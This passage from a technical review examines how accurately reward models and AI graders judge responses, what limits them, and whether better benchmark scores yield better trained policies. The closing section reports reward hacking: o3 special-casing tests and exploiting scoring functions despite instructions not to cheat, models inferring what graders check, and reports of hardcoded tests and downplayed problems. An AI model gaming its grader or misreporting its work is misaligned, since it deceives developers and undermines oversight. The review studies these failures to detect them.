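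The best score on human votes had hardly changed since 2024, when Frick and colleagues got 68.6% from a group of AI judges. Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor on correctness but seven points worse on votes. If only ability limited graders, their scores on correctness and votes should rise together more closely. The pattern is consistent with a limit set by disagreement and inconsistency among voters, but it would also appear if newer models applied a stricter standard than the voters, for example by penalizing errors that voters missed.

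### Whether a better score produces a better policy

To test whether PPE predicts training results, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the preferred one, and a response drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected one. The researchers then trained each copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a direct alignment method.

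Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the results. The best policy was rated 1216 and the original model 1178, so the policy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

A reward model's accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings better than its accuracy on correctness did. The researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77, but with only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They had also compared many possible measures before choosing the most predictive. The votes in the benchmark and on the policies came from the same website, so a shared preference for some style of answer would raise the correlation. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness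 did not change.

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, in two ways. They first used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the responses they chose was 0.87.

They then trained a policy, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 of the reward models, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tests, so the last two columns are not on the same scale.

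| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

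The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the top best-of-16 result, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Among the nine well-matched reward models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's final score is 0.72. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but it could not correctly rank the other 14. PPE did little better in the same experiment. Among those 14, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes and the policy's final score is −0.29.

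The reward model's origin mattered more than its score. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, but the differences in their later training were enough to remove most of the benefit. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built from, though they did not establish that this caused the poor results. They recommend that developers apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished reward model.

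### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on how a grader ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses that a policy is likely to write to one prompt. They proved that the time training needs to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to:

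(average variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

If the variance of the reward model's scores is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, because a policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. A reward model that scores three responses 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 may rank them correctly but barely moves the policy towards the best one. A less accurate reward model with widely spaced scores can raise the true reward faster.

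The same reward model can also give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to the policy cannot show this difference.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated true reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They put all the graders' scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

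| Grader | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's responses | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward with compressed differences | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed version of the true reward ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while both kinds of accuracy correlated negatively with it. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

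The less accurate reward models lost their advantage with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model, and it could fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. Variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while accuracy affects how far it can improve before raising the score stops raising the true reward. With a KL penalty, small differences in reward between responses also limit how much the final policy can improve. If the penalty coefficient β is 0.05, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies a response's odds by about 55, but a lead of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.2.

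Compressed scores do less harm under GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation restores the differences between scores, along with any noise in them. Compression doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-N results much better than PPO results.

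Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although some are harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that a wrong score usually has little effect on training if it is below the policy's current average, or if the policy almost never writes the response. It also found that some mistakes help. In the paper's model, the push towards a response is its probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response worth 0.8 in 10% of cases, an excellent one worth 1 in 0.1%, and bad ones worth −1 in the rest. The average reward is −0.82, so the push is 0.1 × 1.62 towards the mediocre response and 0.001 × 1.82 towards the excellent one. The second push is 89 times weaker, so the policy settles on the mediocre response and may take very long to leave it. A grader that wrongly scored the mediocre response as bad would lead the policy straight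 to the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect with automated checks when they trained a policy to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each rule sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both rules led it to learn both. In some other cases, half credit worked better.

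They then trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in a simulated true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified accuracy measure, which ignored errors on responses that scored below the policy's average, usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

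Some graders write an explanation before a verdict, so researchers can check both. Lai and colleagues compared two such graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train a copy of the same policy. Training scores rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

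Their explanation is that RRM-32B more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation, and the better response is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list. A grader that prefers it because of the list reaches the right verdict, but a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

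Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each comparison and judged whether the grader's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled comparisons, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that did not match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the graders that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's final performance (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96).

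The contrast depends heavily on one grader, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for verdicts with matching explanations. The second measure still predicts better, but by much less. Lai and colleagues had trained four of those six graders themselves, two of them specifically to produce matching explanations. The standard for what counted as a good reason also came from Gemini 3 Pro, although people can prefer the same response for different reasons.

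The training results are nonetheless evidence that graders can make an error that accuracy doesn't measure, which is to give a correct verdict with a mismatched explanation. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched explanations also rose, from 40% to 47%. Training it on explanations as well lowered that share to 29%. The policy scored an average of 59.1 when trained with the original grader, 59.4 with the grader trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 with the one trained on both.

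### Benchmarks for culture and personal preference

A benchmark may predict training results better if it tests the skill the policy is supposed to learn. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a test that covers ten cultures and their languages. They used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO, then tested the policies on three benchmarks of cultural knowledge and behavior. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of a general English benchmark.

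The comparison favours CARB because CARB and the final tests both concern culture. It shows that a benchmark's content matters, but not that CARB would predict results on other tasks. CARB also covers only some of the ways people disagree. Its prompts on values come from an international opinion survey, and the grader has to choose the response that suits a particular culture. A grader could get every item right and still choose badly for people who disagree with the prevailing view in their own country.

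*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders account for differences between individuals. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with criteria that matter to the person who asked it, and with two responses, one that meets the criteria and one written to avoid them. Most of the graders saw only the question and the two responses. The best result was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash in one of three subject areas.

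No grader could reliably identify a purely personal preference without information about the person, so this score partly reflects the lack of that information. It is above 50% partly because most people share some of the personal criteria. The responses also differed somewhat in general quality. On questions about society and culture, human raters gave the preferred responses 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30.

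Adding the person's earlier questions to the prompt made the graders less accurate. The graders could not work out from these questions what the person wanted, but they could use an explicit description of it. When a separate model first turned the questions into a list of likely criteria, the graders' accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level.

Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts training results better than earlier personalized benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, based on six reward models and a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. If the six reward models were ranked at random, the correlation would be 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues' confidence intervals show how precisely they measured each reward model's accuracy, and adding many more questions would not make up for having only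 six reward models.

The researchers who built these benchmarks all tested their own, and each group found that its benchmark predicted at least one kind of result better than the alternatives did. Other researchers found the same benchmarks less predictive. For example, Lai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 for accuracy on RewardBench 2.

### Graders compared with people

A more direct way to separate grader error from disagreement between people is to compare, on the same items, how often the grader agrees with a person and how often two people agree with each other. If the grader's rate is lower, the grader must be making some errors, because a grader that imitated a randomly chosen person would match the human rate.

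In OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test of professional work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The best possible predictor of an expert's verdict would therefore have scored at least five points higher than the grader. Much of the grader's remaining disagreement with experts came from the experts' own disagreement and inconsistency. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, GPT-4.1 judged whether responses met criteria that doctors had written. In five of seven subject areas, its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts better than the average doctor's did.

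A grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still be below the noise ceiling. If that rate is 73%, the grader may have up to 11 percentage points to gain.

The grader's mistakes may also do more damage than human raters' mistakes, even if they are equally common, because a policy can learn to trigger one grader's recurring mistakes, while those of many raters partly cancel out. Agreement with people on a fixed set of responses is weak evidence that the grader will agree with them on the unusual responses a policy may write after long training.

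High agreement can even result from errors that the grader and the raters share. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons, all the raters prefer a response with impressive links that do not work. A grader that makes the same mistake could agree with them every time, while one that checked the links would agree only 80% of the time. Because the worse grader could have the higher agreement rate, a developer would need an independent check of the facts to tell which is better.

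Comparing an AI judge with people also requires knowing both how often the judge agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. Ma and colleagues report that their AI judge and human raters favoured the same response in 97.5% of pairs, but they do not report how often two people agreed. The pairs were also easy, since one response in each was deliberately written to avoid what the person wanted.

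PPE would be a good place to measure how often two voters agree, because its best scores for predicting human preferences have stayed near 70% while scores on correctness have risen. It currently has only one vote per comparison. If 70% is close to the noise ceiling, two voters should agree on 58% to 70% of comparisons. A clearly higher rate would mean that graders could still get better at predicting voters' preferences.

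## Studies of whether graders improve with scale

Reward models should make fewer grading errors as they grow and train on more data, but on matters of taste their improvement should level off because people disagree. Researchers can test this by training reward models of several sizes and testing each on both questions with right answers and matters of taste.

### An early estimate

In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. For their helpfulness comparisons, they fitted this formula:

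accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(parameters / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(comparisons / 80,000)

They do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.6 percentage points and a tenfold increase in comparisons adds 3.5. If it is base 10, the gains are 0.7 and 1.5 points. Either way, the gains are small, and ten times the comparisons helps about twice as much as ten times the parameters.

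The formula has no upper limit, so it cannot be used to predict where accuracy would stop improving. The project's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on 63% of comparisons, which would mean that noise in the labels limits accuracy to 75% or less. If the formula's logarithm is natural, ten times as much data could be enough to reach that limit. But the agreement rate came from about 320 comparisons on which the reward models were also several percentage points less accurate than usual, so the limit for the whole dataset may be higher. The formula did not fit the results for a dataset of summaries.

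Average accuracy also doesn't show that the reward models were less accurate when both responses had high scores. These comparisons matter most late in training.

Larger reward models were also less affected when two standards conflicted. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, and in one test they gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight. This raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. A larger model may be better at recognizing from the conversation which standard applies. That would reduce conflicts that can be resolved from the text, but not those that depend on who is asking.

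### Fifteen million forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, used votes from public forums in *WorldPM*. They paired replies to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the reply with more net upvotes as the preferred one. This produced about 15 million pairs, roughly ninety times as many as Bai and colleagues had.

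They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and then measured the loss on twelve other test sets. The loss is the average penalty from the Bradley-Terry formula, so lower is better.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets) | Loss falls with more data | Falls | Falls |
| Right answers (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on some, rises on others | Falls consistently |
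| Subjective preference (3 sets) | No fall | No fall | No fall |

The tests with planted flaws used responses that were factually inaccurate, incomplete or off topic. Improvement on these tests suggests that more data can make a reward model less likely to give a high score to a polished but bad response. The tests with right answers covered programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions. On the harder of these, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse as training continued, while the largest model improved.

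The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by HelpSteer2's trained raters, and labels that GPT-4 produced from written guidelines. More data did not reduce the loss on any of them, and sometimes the loss rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model.

This seems to directly support the disagreement hypothesis. If 70% of raters prefer one response and 30% the other, even a perfect predictor has an average penalty of 0.61, however large it is. On a question with a right answer, the penalty can fall to zero. Such a minimum would explain why loss keeps falling on questions with right answers but not on matters of taste.

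### Other explanations for the flat trend

The GPT-4 labels give good reason to doubt that disagreement between people explains why the loss did not fall. These labels came mainly from one AI judge applying one set of guidelines, so such disagreement can't have affected them much, but the loss on them did not fall either.

A noise ceiling would also not make the loss rise. A rising loss means the predictions have moved away from the raters' choices or become too confident. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one response, and the model predicts a 95% chance that a rater will prefer it. The model's average loss is 0.93, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%, even though it picks the more popular response every time. Loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same.

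Wang and colleagues examined style as a possible cause. Forum voters tend to favour longer replies, and early in training the model relied on length more than the voters did. It was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter reply had won. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs won by shorter replies and held steady on the rest. The model was relying less on length, which made it worse at predicting Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, since both favour long, formatted responses.

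To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a second formula that predicted each label from the difference in the model's scores and the difference in style, measured by length and the number of lists, headings and bold phrases. This adjustment changed the results little for HelpSteer2's trained raters but greatly for the Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the change grew with model size and training data. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still did not help. The fit also rescaled the scores, which would correct uniform overconfidence, so neither uniform overconfidence nor these style features fully explains the flat trend.

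Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test raters differ in other ways too. A test of the same reward models with two AI judges supports this, because the benefit of more forum data depended on the judge. For each prompt, the reward model chose the best of 256 responses, and a judge compared that response with another model's. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told that answers should be concise, results improved until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge simply picks the best output "from a human perspective", the largest reward model did best after 0.6 million pairs.

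Sometimes the test raters were wrong. One Arena user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It does not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user voted for a response that claimed to prove the false statement over one that gave this counterexample. The WorldPM model scored the response with the counterexample higher, and this counted as an error.

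The strongest evidence against a ceiling comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three other preference datasets, starting from either an ordinary Qwen model or one already trained on the forum votes. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the Arena votes, without adjusting for style.

| Preference dataset | 7 billion, ordinary | 72 billion, ordinary | 7 billion, after forum votes | 72 billion, after forum votes |
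|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.8% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 60.9% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 65.5% | 67.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |

The larger model did better in every comparison, although its advantage on the ordinary HelpSteer2 run was only 0.2 points. Changing the dataset often mattered more than a tenfold increase in size. Training on forum votes first also helped every time, so the model had learned something about what Arena voters wanted even though its predictions of their votes had not improved. The flat trend is therefore mainly evidence of a mismatch between the training and test labels. There must be a noise ceiling above these scores, but WorldPM did not measure it.

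Wang and colleagues also argue that contradictory forum votes express real preferences rather than noise. They used an existing reward model to find pairs in which the vote contradicted its scores, and trained a new model on only those pairs. The new model agreed with Arena voters only about 38% of the time and chose correct answers only 36% of the time, so it had learned a consistent but opposite standard. The selection alone could produce this result, because training on pairs that contradict a reward model's scores teaches the new model to reverse them. The experiment cannot show whether the voters were mistaken or wanted something different.

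### Cleaner labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tried to improve preference labels as well as increase their number. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them written and labelled by AI models. Human annotators checked a small share, using search engines and AI assistants and running tests on any code. Groups of language models then labelled other pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Two reward models trained on these results helped to sort the remaining pairs, leaving 26 million for training.

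More data helped only after this curation. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model. Adding curated pairs kept improving it, and a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 of them beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Reversing the labels of pairs that the curation had discarded and adding those pairs back improved the results further, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

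A smaller experiment shows that the improvement came from letting annotators check the facts. A reward model trained on the starting data averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Annotators' checks raised this to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had a description of what a good response needed, and to 74.2 when they could use the tools as well. The same people produced much more useful labels with this help, which fits the grader-error hypothesis because the information removed errors that more opinions would have left in place.

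The process also avoided disagreement, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. The method's success therefore shows how much wrong labels had limited reward models, but not how well a single reward model can serve people who want different things.

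The researchers trained models of several sizes on the curated data. These are the scores of the four built from Qwen3.

| Parameters | PPE human votes | PPE correctness | Questions with several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.3 | 68.3 | 34.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6 | 70.5 | 48.7 |
| 4 billion | 69.5 | 74.7 | 67.4 |
| 8 billion | 70.6 | 75.1 | 72.9 |

Accuracy on human votes rose by 5.3 points, not much less than the 6.8-point rise on correctness. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, as in WorldPM's test, so the flat trend in that test does not hold for subjective labels in general. The biggest improvement was on the RewardBench 2 questions with several right answers.

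A model built from Llama 3.1 8B did much better still, predicting 77.3% of the human votes. If that score is fair, the ceiling is at least 77.3%, and two voters would have to agree on at least 65% of comparisons. A lower ceiling had seemed possible because all the AI judges that Lai and colleagues tested scored below 70%. The Llama model's seven-point lead over the Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the same data, has no clear explanation. The researchers removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmarks, and a stricter search found no remaining contamination.

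Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes best predicted the Arena votes in PPE, scoring 69.4%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on all the datasets combined. On RM-Bench, which tests whether graders can judge content regardless of style, the Arena model scored 58.4 and the combined model 70.2, the reverse of the mismatch in WorldPM. Some votes may appear in both the training set and the PPE test, which could have raised the 69.4% score. The researchers do not report checking for overlap in this comparison.

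### Whether the gains reach the policy

Better graders improved policies in both projects. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models, only one of which had first been trained on forum votes. With that reward model, the policy's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on programming and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 90.9 to 91.0 on AlpacaEval. The programming and writing tests were the company's own and followed the method of Arena Hard, whose standard suits WorldPM's tendency to score concise answers higher.

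Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different reward models and compared the resulting policies on four tests of general conversation. The average score was 34.4 with their older 27-billion-parameter reward model, 38.2 with the new 4-billion one and 40.9 with the new 8-billion one. Cleaner labels therefore made up for a much smaller grader. None of these results shows whether a better grader narrows the gap for people whose tastes differ from the judge's.

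### More votes per judgment

A developer can also use more computation each time a grader makes a judgment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, studied graders that write out their reasoning and then name the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, and developers often use the probability of the word that names the winner. But this probability is usually close to 1 once the grader has written an argument for one side, so it carries little information about how much better that response is.

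RRC replaces the probability with a count of wins. In one version, the grader compares the policy's responses to a prompt with one another, and each response gets a reward proportional to the number of others it beats. In another, the grader compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses. The grader can judge each pair eight times, with the majority deciding the winner.

With an 8-billion-parameter grader, replacing probabilities with counts of wins against reference responses raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 39.4%. Using eight votes per pair added another 1.9 points, for a score of 41.3%. Across the other grader sizes and versions, voting added between 1.3 and 1.7 points for policies that reasoned before answering. For policies that did not, the effect ranged from −0.4 to 2.1 points. The gains from voting shrank as the number of votes increased.

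In one comparison, using a larger grader worked better than taking more votes from a smaller one. A 3-billion-parameter grader with eight votes per pair produced a policy that scored 37.5% on one benchmark, while an 8-billion-parameter grader with a single vote produced one that scored 39.4%, with about a third of the computation. On some of the other benchmarks, the two policies scored about the same.

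All eight votes come from the same grader, so they reduce its inconsistency but not its bias. If a list or a confident tone misleads a grader so that it picks the right response only 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes is right only 27% of the time. The extra votes also don't represent more people.

The benefit can be small, as in the figures Liu and colleagues collected for J1, another family of reasoning judges. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 59.2% to 61.9% on correctness, but only from 60.3% to 60.6% on human votes. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, the gains were 0.8 and 0.7 points. The larger judge's single verdicts were more accurate than the smaller judge's by 13.7 points on correctness and 6.0 points on human votes.

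### Longer reasoning before a verdict

Longer reasoning can help a grader much more than repeated votes when the question has a right answer. Liu and colleagues report results for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on JudgeBench, which asks a grader to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to a difficult question. The model has three settings for how much it reasons.

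| Subject | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 83.4% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Programming | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% |

The gains were largest on questions that a judge can work through by reasoning. Knowledge questions improved much less, presumably because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The Skywork reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B writes no reasoning, but it scored 76.6% on the knowledge questions. On reasoning questions it scored 75.5%, well below o3-mini at medium effort. JudgeBench has no questions of taste, so these results do not show whether reasoning also helps a model predict what people prefer.

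### Predicting how people will split

When people disagree about which response is better, a useful judge would predict what share of them prefer each one. A developer could then have people review the cases where the judge predicts disagreement, or let the policy ask what the user wants. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models with 8 to 671 billion parameters predict such disagreement.

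The researchers used five datasets with several human labels per item: one on preferences between chatbot responses, one on hate speech, and three on emotions in online posts. Each model predicted the share of people who would choose a given label, either by stating that share directly or by answering ten times. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which they class as trained on verifiable rewards, with ordinary RLHF models built from the same base models.

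The reasoning models came closer to the true split in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on items where between a third and half of the raters disagreed with the majority. The difference makes sense if the reasoning models tend to make confident predictions. A prediction of 95% is only five points off when everyone agrees, but 35 points off when people split 60–40. Longer reasoning did not reliably help on the contested items.

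Asking the RLHF models to reason step by step improved their predictions on contested items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on tasks with a single correct answer makes models less able to represent several valid views. The comparison cannot fully isolate that cause, because the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models learned by imitating the largest one's reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect on graders used in RLHF is also uncertain, because only one of the five datasets concerned chatbot responses.

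Larger models helped least on the contested items. Predictions of the majority label tended to improve with model size in 87% of the settings, but predictions of the split on contested items tended to improve in only 57%. A developer who chooses a judge by its accuracy on majority labels could therefore keep paying for larger models that are little better at recognizing disagreement.

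## Reports of reward hacking in current models

Developers usually measure a grader's accuracy before training, on responses from the untrained policy or from other models. During training, the policy may learn to produce wrong responses that the grader accepts. The same grader then makes more mistakes than the earlier test indicated. This makes it harder to divide residual error between inaccurate graders and disagreement among raters, because neither the grader's benchmark score nor the agreement rate between raters measures the increase in mistakes.

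### How a fixed grader becomes less accurate

Suppose a test suite wrongly accepts 2% of ordinary wrong programs. It also accepts every program that special-cases the tests by looking up the expected outputs. If s is the share of wrong programs that special-case the tests, the suite's false positive rate is:

0.02 × (1 − s) + s

As special-casing programs rise from 1% to 50% of wrong answers, the share of wrong answers that the test suite accepts rises from about 3% to 51%. If the suite never rejects a correct program, Youden's index falls from 0.97 to 0.49.

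Suppose also that 50% of the policy's programs were correct before training and 80% are correct afterwards, and that half of the programs still wrong after training special-case the tests. The pass rate then rises from 51% to 90%. A developer who corrected the final pass rate using the original 3% would conclude that about 90% of the programs were correct, when only 80% are. If users complained, the developer might attribute the complaints to differences in taste, since the tests had looked so accurate.

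One wrong answer that always passes can eventually displace correct ones, but how soon it spreads depends on how common it is at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics to predict this. The researchers measured how common each behavior was just before reinforcement learning, and found that this predicted the final policy only partly, because some behaviors became far more or less common during training. Adding the behavior's advantage under the reward improved the predictions. In GRPO, a behavior that appears in a fraction π of responses, with mean advantage Ā, gains this much log-weight (the logarithm of its unnormalized probability) per batch:

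κη × π × Ā

Here κη is a constant of the training recipe. If the behavior's average reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives, its mean advantage is g × (1 − π), so its growth is proportional to g × π(1 − π). A behavior at 1% therefore grows 25 times more slowly than one at 50%. If g stays constant, almost half of the time it takes to get from 1% to 50% is spent getting from 1% to 2%, and about an eighth is spent getting from 10% to 50%. A developer who checks for hacking early in training may find almost none and still have a serious problem later.

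### What outside testers and developers have found

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published some of the best-documented cases. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on two sets of tasks. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in over 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

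These cases do not look like misunderstandings about what the user wanted. After o3 planned one of the hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no each time. On one task, instructions not to cheat barely reduced the hacking. Even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one similar case among them.

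METR's tests show what o3 had learned to do, but they don't measure how much reward hacking had distorted its training, because the test scores were not used as rewards. Many of o3's attempts at reward hacking also failed, so the number of attempts differs from the number of grader errors. For the same reason, METR found many more cases when it read every run on the affected tasks than when it read only the runs with unusually high scores.

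METR's counts are probably too low. METR compared two ways of finding hacks, a language model that read transcripts and a check for unusually high scores, on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases, the language model found two more, and the score check found one more. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is about six, including one that neither method found. But the sample is tiny, and both methods would tend to miss a subtle hack that earned an ordinary score.

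*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several 2026 reports of reward hacking in models newer than o3. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and recorded the highest cheating rate it had detected in any public model using the same agent software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing, describes early versions that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

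Grader awareness does not always appear in a model's written reasoning. A monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal patterns differed between training tasks that were easy to hack and tasks that were not, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so some of the reward depended on that representation. That part of the reward did not necessarily come from cheating, because a model can also use information about its grader to give a correct answer in the required format.

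The problem also affects models that companies use only internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, one Anthropic agent in that study exploited a loophole even though its instructions prohibited cheating and workarounds. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely hardcode test cases, train on the test set and downplay problems to score well.

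A gap in a grader does not always lead to reward hacking. MBPP's original tests accept many wrong programs, yet such programs did not become more common in Zhang's training runs. Reward hacking is more likely when a policy has learned to look for gaps.

### Policies that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. They call this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developers intend, because a reward-seeking model then behaves the same as a model that does what the developers intend. The researchers therefore created cases where the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

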